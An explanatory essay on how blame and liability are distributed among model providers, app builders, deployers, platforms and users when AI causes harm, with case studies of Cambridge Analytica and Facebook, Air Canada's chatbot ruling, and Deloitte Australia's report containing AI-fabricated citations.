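# Who gets blamed when AI causes harm: model providers, app builders, deployers, platforms and users

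## The AI supply chain and what it means to blame one part of it

An AI supply chain is the set of parties whose work combines into one AI product, from the company that trains the underlying model to the person who types a question into the finished app. Most companies that sell AI products did not make the AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, partner with or compete against one another, based on a search of news stories, press releases and company blogs that started from 36 large model developers. When an AI product harms somebody, the press, users and regulators can blame any of several parties, and the one they blame may not be the one that could have prevented the harm.

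Suppose a pharmacy chain buys a chatbot from a start-up to answer customers' questions about their medicines. The start-up pays a large AI company for access to a language model, and adds written instructions, a database of medicines and a screen with the pharmacy's logo. Customers download the app from an app store. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot answers yes. It should have answered no, or at least told her to ask a pharmacist first, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Two days later she is admitted to hospital.

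### Who controls what

In this example the large AI company is the model provider, the start-up is the app builder and the pharmacy is the deployer. The app store is a platform, a word that also covers social networks and cloud hosts. "Upstream" means nearer the model's maker, "downstream" nearer the customer. (Lawmakers give "provider" and "deployer" meanings of their own.)

| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
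|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the AI company) | Training, safety tests before release, updates, rules of use, and whether to cut a customer off | Test results and perhaps some of the traffic; little about who is asking or why |
| App builder (the start-up) | Instructions to the model, the data it can reach, filters, and permissions, meaning what the software may do without a person's approval | Conversations and errors in its own product; not how the model learned, or what changed in an update |
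| Deployer (the pharmacy) | Whether to use the chatbot at all, for which questions, and with how much supervision by staff | Its customers, their prescriptions and their complaints; little of the machinery |
| Platform (the app store) | Whether to list the app, on what terms, and when to remove it | The app's description, reviews and complaints |
| User (the customer) | What she types, and whether she checks the answer | The answer |

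Some companies have more than one of these roles. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download and run gives up most of its power to monitor the model or cut off anyone's access.

Most of the trouble comes from the right-hand column. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) goes through it with slightly different labels, calling the start-up the deployer and the pharmacy the user. The model's developer knows its limits and known failures, but not how people will use it. The firm that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it adapts the model for the setting where the harm occurs. The business at the end knows its own risks best but may not know of weaknesses that others found upstream, which a supplier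 may have kept confidential or may not know about either. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. Microsoft, which sells both AI models and cloud hosting, paid for this research, but the point does not depend on who made it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) takes much the same view from an engineering perspective, that each party can generally see and control only the parts it manages.

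Their example of components failing together is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. One component fetches his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another organisation's model writes a reply suited to a crisis. A passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Testing the model alone would miss this, and testing the finished app might catch the bad result without revealing its source.

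An update to one company's product can also cause harm through another company's product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital where one company's software transcribes doctors' speech and another's uses the resulting records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The transcription company ships an update that is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis scores drift, doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis company, which may not know that the transcription company exists. The hospitals' decision is sensible, since the product they were paying for had stopped working, but it puts the blame on the wrong company.

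### Cause, blame and liability

Every party in the pharmacy example helped cause the bleeding, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. If the app store had rejected the app, the customer would presumably have asked a person. But hardly anyone would blame the app store for that reason alone.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that causing an outcome only makes someone a candidate for moral responsibility. How much responsibility they bear depends on whether they could have acted otherwise, and the usual excuses are ignorance and compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse people who chose not to know or were negligent in not finding out. Thompson is writing about individuals inside organisations, but the test applies fairly well to companies in a supply chain. A start-up that never asked its chatbot about drug interactions has a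 weak excuse if it says it did not know the answers were bad.

Legal liability can differ from both. Courts can order a manufacturer to pay for a defective product without finding that it was careless, and a company that behaved badly may owe nothing because the victim cannot prove that its conduct caused the harm. Contracts also shift liability. Hopkins and colleagues note that model providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, leaving downstream companies to bear the losses.

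Public blame is a judgment by the press, users or regulators that a party is at fault, together with the loss of customers, reputation or freedom that follows. It can come within hours, without a trial.

### How people arrive at blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out what they call the path model, in which a person who is deciding whether to blame someone works through these questions:

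1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did some agent, a person or a group, cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? A good reason, such as self-defence, reduces the blame.
5. If not, did the agent have a duty to prevent it, and the capacity to prevent it?

Capacity covers the ability to foresee the event and to stop it. People follow this order by default but skip ahead when they already know an answer.

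Most arguments about AI accidents are about question 5, on duty and capacity, since no company in the chain intends to put a customer in hospital. The pharmacy has an obvious duty, because advising on medicines is its trade, and it could have sent every question about combining drugs to a pharmacist. The model provider could foresee that its model would sometimes be wrong about drugs, but it had no way of knowing what this customer was taking. When a user sets out to do harm with the product, people judge that user by intention and reasons, but they still judge the companies by duty and capacity.

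Malle and colleagues also argue that blame, unlike anger, needs a justification. People accept "I'm just angry, I don't know why" but not "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". Anyone can therefore check an accusation in the press against the five questions.

The evidence is quite good for the separate steps but thinner for the model of blame as a whole, whose first full tests came from the psychologists who proposed it. In one experiment they review, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident once the experimenters drew attention to something that would have helped, in that case putting on seat belts. A news report that mentions an easy fix will presumably make people blame a company more in the same way, even if the fix only looks easy afterwards. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, objects that the steps may not run in one direction, and that judgments of blame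 and of cause may keep changing each other. If so, people who already distrust a company may see it as a bigger cause than it was.

The model seems to apply to AI. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had 501 people identify mushrooms with the help of an AI app and then imagine that a wrong answer had poisoned a friend. The more participants thought they could have spotted the mistake, the more they blamed themselves. They also blamed the app. Once people learn that software cannot bear fault, that blame may shift to the victim instead of the deployer. This shift is called blame leakage, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explores it with mock jurors.

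### Many hands and crumple zones

One way blame can go wrong is that nobody is blamed. In a 1980 article, Thompson called the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. One of his cases is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers. The US government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims. Yet Thompson reports in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that investigators and courts had still not entirely settled which of the several companies involved were responsible for the spill.

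This happens easily in AI supply chains. The start-up can blame the model, the model provider can blame the start-up's instructions, and both may be sincere. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Another excuse is that a competitor would have sold the pharmacy a chatbot if this start-up had not. Thompson replies that each competitor could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible.

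He also suggests describing the failure narrowly. It is unclear who is responsible when the failure is described as "AI harmed a patient", but "nobody tested the chatbot on common drug interactions before launch" narrows it to one or two parties. This will not always work. Thompson concedes that in large disasters the individual faults, even added together, can still look small beside the harm.

Blame can also fall on the person closest to the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

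Elish's opening example is the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months after the crash, US accident investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver was not blameless, since police believed she had been streaming a television show, but Elish faults the job as well as the driver. Aviation research had shown long before Uber's tests that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in a second.

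Not every automated system has a crumple zone. Elish's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The story had come out slowly, over months of inquiries, and the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. Crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicised accident, when an operator was visibly present and seems to have had a chance to act. In the pharmacy, that operator would be a pharmacist who has to skim several hundred chatbot transcripts per shift.

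### When blame is misplaced

In the cases that follow, blame counts as misplaced when it is out of proportion to what the party knew or should have known, and to what it could have done about the harm at reasonable cost. The cost criterion draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the costs of an accident should often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply.

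Suppose the pharmacy could have a pharmacist answer every question about combining drugs for £20,000 a year, while the start-up could build an automatic check into its product for £60,000 a year. If the pharmacy is the start-up's only customer, the pharmacy is the cheapest cost avoider. If thirty pharmacies use the product, having pharmacists answer the questions would cost £600,000 a year in total, so the start-up becomes the cheapest cost avoider, even though the chatbot and the mistake are the same.

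This yardstick is open to dispute because the people who know what prevention would cost mostly work for the companies that might be blamed, and they have an incentive to overstate the cost. Calabresi's idea also doesn't settle moral fault. The party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply may have had no reason to expect it, so blame must also depend on what each party knew. Reed and colleagues want regulators to take a similar approach, allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated business at the end of the chain as the main responsible party.

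A rival view is that whoever profits most from the product should answer for the harm, because they gained from the risk, even if somebody else could have prevented it more cheaply. Thompson reports a related argument, that whole organisations should be blamed because they have the greatest capacity to compensate victims and carry out reforms. This is a persuasive account of who should pay, especially for the woman in hospital. It is less persuasive about who should have acted differently, because if the model provider takes the blame for every bad app built on its model, the start-up and the pharmacy have less reason to test theirs.

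Each real case raises the same four questions:

- Who could have prevented the harm, given what they knew and what it would have cost them?
- Whom did the press name?
- Whom did users and regulators pursue, through complaints, lawsuits, investigations or simply by leaving?
- What did each party change afterwards? A change is not a confession, since companies also change things to make a story go away. But a fix that turns out to be quick and cheap is decent evidence that its owner could have made it earlier.

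## Cambridge Analytica and Facebook

In March 2018 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained personal data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge. The data came from a personality quiz that only about 270,000 people took, and the firm used it to target political advertisements. The episode predates today's chatbots and involved simple machine learning, but its supply chain was much like the pharmacy's. Facebook was the platform, and Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, was the app builder. Cambridge Analytica was the deployer, and election campaigns were its customers.

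### From a quiz to a voter file

Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell political campaigns a way to target ads to voters based on their personalities. Academics at Cambridge had found that the pages a person "likes" on Facebook predict their score on a standard personality test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, described what happened next in its complaint against the firm, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019).

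Kogan was useful to the firm because he already had a Facebook app, which he had set up for his university research. Facebook had long let apps collect data on the people who installed them and on those people's friends, even if the friends had never used the app. In April 2014 it announced that it would end apps' access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan's app qualified for the extra year, while a new app would not have.

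In June 2014 Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract with SCL Elections, a British affiliate of Cambridge Analytica. The project had four steps:

1. A survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer a personality questionnaire and connect their Facebook accounts. About half refused at first to share their Facebook data. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would not download names or anything else identifying. The promise was false, because the app took each person's Facebook ID, a number that leads straight to a profile.
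2. The app downloaded the quiz-takers' birthdates, cities and likes, and the same details, with names, for their friends.
3. Kogan trained an algorithm on the quiz-takers to predict personality from likes alone, then ran it on the friends, who had answered no questions.
4. He matched the resulting scores to US voter records and sent them to Cambridge Analytica.

The firm and its affiliate paid all the costs, more than $500,000, and wrote some of the questions.

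The figures quoted for this episode measure different things. The FTC counts 250,000 to 270,000 Americans who authorised the app and 50 to 65 million of their friends, so each quiz-taker exposed roughly 200 other people. Cambridge Analytica obtained matched records on about 30 million US voters. *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018), by Facebook's chief technology officer, gave the well-known figure of 87 million as the most people whose data the firm might have received. Facebook did not know exactly what the app had passed on.

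Cambridge Analytica's customers included Ted Cruz's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination and later Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The company denied using Kogan's data in its work for Trump. Investigators have never established which campaign advertisements, if any, depended on that data.

### What Facebook knew

Facebook had a chance to stop Kogan before he had collected much data for Cambridge Analytica. On 6 May 2014, he asked for permission to keep gathering extra data for research after the one-year grace period. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), wrote in the letter closing its investigation that Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms of service. Facebook left his existing access in place, and he signed the contract with SCL four weeks after making the request.

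The US financial regulator, the SEC (2019), traced what Facebook's staff learned after that:

- **September 2015:** Employees in political advertising asked for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica was scraping user data, meaning copying it automatically. They had described the firm as "sketchy (to say the least)".
- **December 2015:** *The Guardian* reported that Kogan had harvested data on tens of millions of users for the firm. Within days Kogan and the firm privately confirmed the transfer of personality scores. Facebook told them to delete the data.
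- **June 2016:** Kogan certified that he had handed over names, birthdays and likes as well as scores.
- **April 2017:** Cambridge Analytica certified that it had deleted everything.
- **16 March 2018:** Facebook told the public.

By then more than 30 Facebook employees knew of the transfer, including some senior managers. In its reports to investors, Facebook still described misuse of data as something that might happen, and in 2017 it told reporters that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Vice quoted Carole Cadwalladr, the British journalist who broke much of the story, as saying that Facebook's team lied to her in February 2017 and threatened to sue a year later.

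Facebook also relied on the certificates without verifying them. The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica's staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked, and the FTC said in 2019 that other people still held the data or models built from it.

### Whom people blamed

The first big story, a *Guardian* article from December 2015, named the customer in its headline, which was about Ted Cruz using a firm that had harvested people's data. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from a later shareholder case, lists the article under that headline. By the spring of 2018, the headlines were about Facebook.

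The central facts had hardly changed in those 27 months. But Trump had won the presidency, Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the firm, had come forward with documents, and it had emerged that Facebook had kept quiet. Only Facebook's silence is a good reason to blame it more, though the election result probably accounts for a fair amount of the anger. Denham (2020), then the UK's Information Commissioner, recalls in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation* that the use of personal data became a dinner-table topic, with a television drama and a Netflix documentary.

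Users were angry, but most stayed. In a Pew Research Center survey from May and June 2018, 54% of adult American Facebook users said they had adjusted their privacy settings in the previous year, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. Pew did not ask whether Cambridge Analytica was the reason, and most of that year came before the scandal. Facebook's 2018 revenue was $55.8 billion, up 37% from 2017.

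*Regional Differences in Information Privacy Concerns After the Facebook-Cambridge Analytica Data Scandal* (2022) compared English and Spanish tweets about the scandal and found more emphasis on data collection in the English ones. It measured what worried people, which is not quite the same as whom they blamed.

Facebook's shares fell by nearly 7% on 19 March 2018, the first trading day after the reports. They fell again on 4 April, when Facebook raised its count of affected users from about 50 million to 87 million, according to *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (Segarra, 2018). By mid-May the price had returned to its level before the scandal.

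### The penalties

Regulators pursued the app builder, the deployer and the platform, but nearly all the money came from the platform.

| Party | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Kogan | FTC, 2019 | Restrictions on how he does business; an order to delete the data; no fine |
| Alexander Nix, chief executive of Cambridge Analytica | FTC, 2019 | The same |
| | UK Insolvency Service | Seven-year ban from acting as a company director |
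| Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections | FTC, 2019 | Complaint for deception, after the firm had filed for bankruptcy |
| | ICO | £18,000 fine for ignoring an enforcement notice |
| Facebook | FTC, 2019 | $5 billion and a 20-year order on how it handles privacy |
| | SEC, 2019 | $100 million for misleading investors |
| | ICO | £500,000, which Facebook paid in November 2019 |
| | Users' class action | $725 million settlement |
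| | 46 US states and two territories, August 2026 | $459.3 million settlement |
| | New Mexico, October 2026 | $25 billion; Facebook plans to appeal |
| Facebook's directors | Shareholders in Delaware | $190 million settlement |

None of these actions was against a US campaign that had hired the firm.

The table does not rank the parties by fault. The FTC could fine Facebook because the company was already under a 2012 order not to mislead users about privacy. The agency generally cannot fine first offenders, such as Kogan and Nix, for deception. Cambridge Analytica had no money left to collect.

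The $5 billion penalty was the largest that any authority had imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy, equal to a little over one month of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The order also set up an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify every quarter that the company was complying (FTC, 2019). He would face personal penalties for a false certification. The commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two. Consumer Reports (2019), a US consumer group, welcomed the action but said it was not enough to make a real difference.

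The New Mexico penalty is five times as large, and it is for false statements Facebook made to the public. A jury found in September 2026 that the company, now called Meta, had broken state consumer law more than 43 million times. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reports that Facebook had promised after the scandal to investigate other apps, and that some of the false statements were about that investigation. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219 billion. Stan (2026), in *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*, reports that the judge cut this to $25 billion. The case also covered Facebook's hate speech rules, so only part of the penalty relates to Cambridge Analytica. Meta's lawyers argued for no more than $3.4 billion, objecting that the jury never found that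 anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements or been harmed. The judge thought the deception was intentional. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that Meta's shares rose 2% on the day of the ruling.

Two months earlier, Meta had settled with most of the other states, mainly over harm to children. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) points out that the states gave up Cambridge Analytica claims, even those based on facts that nobody yet knows. *Meta beerdigt Cambridge Analytica-Verantwortung* (Beckedahl, 2026) complains that the deal came just before a September hearing, after which Meta would have had to hand over more internal documents.

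### How well the methods worked

The story that reached the public in 2018 was that Cambridge Analytica had taken people's data and used it to build something like a psychological weapon. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker.

Denham's staff went through 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In her closing letter to Parliament in October 2020, she concluded that the firm's methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". Its analysts had downloaded free software libraries and tried different models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about their bosses' public claims.

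The firm claimed in its marketing to have 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. Most of the data the firm did have came from sources other than Facebook. One supplier provided about 3,000 data points per person on 100 million people, and two others provided about 500 per person on 160 million. Facebook likes added about 570 per person on 30 million.

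The letter also dealt with Brexit. Kogan had sold the firm data about US voters, so the firm could not have used them in the 2016 referendum, and the ICO found that the firm had no involvement in the campaign beyond some early enquiries. Many newspapers reported this as an exoneration. Byline Times (2020) objected that informed critics had never alleged that connection, and that the letter was limited in scope. The objection has some merit, since Denham also wrote that the firm's data practices would probably have led to further action had it stayed in business.

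There is no good evidence that Kogan's data changed an election, although the ICO studied what the firm did, not how people voted, and even a crude prediction can be useful to an advertiser. People who blamed Facebook for Trump's victory on these grounds were largely relying on Cambridge Analytica's own sales claims.

### Did Facebook deserve the largest share?

Under Malle and colleagues' path model, Kogan and Nix are easy to blame. According to the FTC, they deliberately lied to quiz-takers, apparently only for money. Nobody has shown that Facebook wanted this to happen, so the case against it rests on its duty and capacity to prevent it.

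Facebook had a duty to protect user data because the 2012 order required it to run a reasonable privacy programme. It also had the capacity to do so, since it controlled developers' access to the data. The FTC alleges that Facebook generally did not screen developers or their apps before giving them access to vast amounts of data, and only required developers to agree to its rules. The FTC also alleges that Facebook enforced those rules inconsistently, often according to whether it was making money from the developer.

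The timing is, if anything, more damaging to Facebook. Kogan began collecting the data for Cambridge Analytica in the summer of 2014, when Facebook had already decided that apps should not have friends' data but had given existing apps a year to comply. Without that year, his app would have reached about 270,000 people instead of more than 50 million. Thousands of honest developers had built products on the old rules, so a year's notice was a normal courtesy. But Facebook could still have checked the apps that were collecting the most data, or asked why an academic wanted data he had no right to keep collecting. The need to give developers notice also doesn't explain why Facebook didn't tell the affected users after December 2015, when doing so would have caused it little harm beyond embarrassment.

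The friends could have done little to protect themselves. The FTC alleges that Facebook kept sharing a person's data with friends' apps even if that person had chosen the most restrictive privacy settings. The setting that stopped this was on a separate page for apps. Late in 2012, four months after its settlement with the FTC became final, Facebook removed the notice about this sharing from its main privacy page.

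Critics who think the story misdirected attention complain, among other things, that it presented a general practice as the misconduct of one rogue firm. Any developer with an older app could collect friends' data as Kogan did. When Facebook investigated other apps after the scandal, its internal report showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had had access to user data. Kint, who emphasizes this finding, notes that the report came out only through litigation, five years later, and that few people noticed. Access does not prove misuse, though, and Meta's lawyers told the New Mexico jury that the state had found only one other data breach in five years of looking. Nobody outside the company is well placed to say how many breaches there were.

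Another complaint is that the outrage was about data leaving Facebook, when most of the political targeting happened inside it. AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor that placed advertisements for SCL and for several Brexit campaigns, used Facebook's standard tools in some campaigns to pick audiences by age, location, gender and interests. In others it uploaded the campaign's own list and had Facebook find similar people. Anyone with an advertising account could do this without a quiz or a leak. The suppliers of most of Cambridge Analytica's data also attracted far less attention than Facebook, even though the ICO later audited the major data brokers.

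Facebook seems to deserve the largest share of the blame for the loss of the data and the silence afterwards. Kogan and Nix behaved worse, but there will always be people willing to lie for a contract, and only Facebook could have stopped all of them at once. Blame for the election result is misplaced by the standard of knowledge, capacity and cost, because nobody has demonstrated an effect on it. The public mostly did not distinguish between blame for the data loss and blame for the election.

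### What Facebook closed

On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks after its first public statement, Facebook announced nine sets of changes in a post by Schroepfer. Apps could no longer see an event's guest list or a group's member list, or ask for a user's religion, politics, relationship status or reading habits. Facebook began to cut off apps' access to a person's data if the person had not used them for three months, and to require its approval for many kinds of access that had been open to any developer. It also stopped people from searching for a user by phone number or email address, because it believed that outsiders could have used the feature to copy most users' public profiles.

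Facebook did all this in a few weeks, which suggests that it could have done much of it earlier. But much of the disruption fell on outsiders. Calendars and ticketing services had used the events data, and tools for running business pages had relied on the pages data. Searches by phone number or email made up 7% of all searches in Bangladesh, where they help people whose languages take longer to type. On the day of the announcement, the dating app Tinder, which many people logged into through Facebook, locked users out. AdExchanger reported that Zuckerberg conceded it was "not unreasonable" for an outside app to work with a Facebook group, but said that too many people could have seen other members' posts.

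Some of the changes addressed an ongoing problem. Facebook had promised to end apps' access to friends' data by 2015, but the FTC alleges that it kept sharing the data with some apps until at least June 2018. Other changes, such as the limits on group and event data, had little to do with what Kogan did.

Academics also lost access. Before 2018, social scientists had used Facebook's application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software fetch data, to study how news and propaganda spread on public pages. In a 2019 article, the media scholar Axel Bruns called the closure an "APIcalypse" and argued that the platforms were using the scandal as an excuse to shut out critical research. Deen Freelon, who studies political communication, had advised colleagues in 2018 to learn web scraping, which often breaks a platform's terms of service.

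Facebook has some defence. Kogan was an academic who had applied for extended access in the name of research. The ICO found that he had shared data with people at the universities of Cambridge and Toronto, and that various people were keeping data in personal Gmail accounts, so a university affiliation did not guarantee careful handling. If platforms expect blame for whatever outsiders do with their data, they also have a reason to stop sharing it.

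As a replacement, Facebook backed Social Science One in April 2018, a scheme under which a committee of academics would choose researchers to receive privacy-protected data. The main dataset did not arrive until 2020. In 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset omitted about half of its American users by mistake, which spoiled a good deal of the work researchers had already done with it. Facebook also kept CrowdTangle, its tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading, running until August 2024.

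## Air Canada's chatbot and Deloitte Australia's report

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, most of the penalties fell on Facebook, the platform that had let the data out. In two more recent cases, the company that dealt with the customer took nearly all the blame, and hardly anyone mentioned the companies behind its software. One case, over an airline ticket, ended with an award of C$812.02. The other was about a consultant's report that cost the Australian government about A$440,000.

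### What the chatbot told the passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could still claim the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Its answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that the discount could not be claimed after travel.

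Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for two one-way tickets and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, but Moffatt refused it and went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

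In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an Air Canada employee argued that the airline was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity claim was Rivers's paraphrase, but many reports presented it as the airline's own words. Air Canada's actual argument was also weak, because companies are generally responsible for what their agents tell customers.

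Rivers found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline owed its customers a duty to take reasonable care that the information was accurate, and it had not done so. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link, but Rivers said the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

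Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, describes the ruling as an incremental step because the law already dealt with companies' liability for their pre-programmed tools.

### Who built the chatbot?

Neither the tribunal nor the main press coverage named a supplier for the chatbot. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. *Incident 639* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the airline as both developer and deployer. The headlines it collects, including those from the BBC and Forbes, are about the airline and its chatbot.

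There may have been no outside supplier, and the chatbot may not have been AI in the current sense. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an Air Canada spokesperson as saying that the airline's chatbot predated generative AI, although Skift (2024), a travel industry publication, treated the case as a warning about the technology behind the latest chatbots. The law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, suggests that the chatbot may have followed rules and given pre-written answers. If so, a person probably wrote the wrong sentence about the 90 days, and the airline could have corrected it by editing the text. That would make Air Canada the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin.

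Air Canada could have brought a supplier into the case. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway* (2024), a post on a Canadian law firm's website, explains that the airline would have named the supplier as a third party and asked it to cover the loss. Moffatt would presumably have sued the supplier too, and the supplier would then have argued that the airline had trained the bot badly. Kirsten Thompson, a lawyer quoted in National Magazine, compares this to an employer suing a staffing agency over a bad temp, with the agency blaming the employer's training. Canadian courts had not yet decided whether a chatbot company owes any duty of care to its customers' customers.

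With less than $900 at stake, nobody had much reason to find out about the chatbot's supplier. Chatbot mistakes probably reach court mostly through small claims like this one, so the facts about the supplier will often stay unknown even when they matter.

### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind automated penalties for people on welfare. The subject was sensitive because an earlier automated scheme, "robodebt", had sent false debt notices to thousands of people. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

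Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the sources did not exist and alerted journalists. Their questions appear in correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, and she confirmed that she had written neither. An article credited to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. A fourth reference gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support advice on software design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Journalists later found an invented quotation from a court case about robodebt.

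Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Just before delivery, the team had used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format" the footnotes from a list of sources. The problem probably arose in completing the footnotes, since a language model will often fill a gap with something plausible.

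Deloitte used ChatGPT and its own platform, MyAssist, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models through Microsoft's cloud. For MyAssist, OpenAI was the model provider, and Deloitte was both app builder and deployer. Deloitte said it had trained the whole team to check AI output against the sources, and that its review had caught some but not all of the errors.

### A disclosure about the wrong tool

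Deloitte apologised to the employment department on 22 August, the day the journalists' questions arrived, and said that the errors were limited to citations. It did not mention AI. In its September letter to the finance department, Deloitte said that AI had caused the errors and that the employment department already knew. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied on 8 September that nobody had told her department this. Deloitte withdrew the statement in a letter of 12 September, which HCAMag quotes in *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

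Rishniw also demanded that Deloitte repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte did. One of her reasons was Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

The department published a corrected report on 3 October. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), in the Australian Financial Review, its methodology section now disclosed the use of a tool based on Azure OpenAI GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted. The department had approved this tool for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had blamed a different tool for the errors. The disclosure left out MyAssist and ChatGPT.

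Most readers could not have known this. Fortune (2025) reported the fabricated references alongside the disclosure about Azure OpenAI, which suggests that Azure OpenAI produced them. OpenAI made the model in either case, so the confusion did not lead readers to blame the wrong model maker. But it obscured the more awkward fact that Deloitte's staff had gone beyond what the client had approved.

### Whom people blamed

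Almost all the anger was directed at Deloitte. Senator Deborah O'Neill said the firm had "a human intelligence problem" and suggested that government buyers might do better with a subscription to ChatGPT, one of the tools involved. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), in the Australian Financial Review, revealed that the partner in charge was leaving. Another senator, Barbara Pocock, said that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. The finance department wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the firm's work. It was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

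In a letter of apology, released as Deloitte (2025), the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, took responsibility for skipping "appropriate review and oversight processes". Deloitte did not publicly blame its suppliers.

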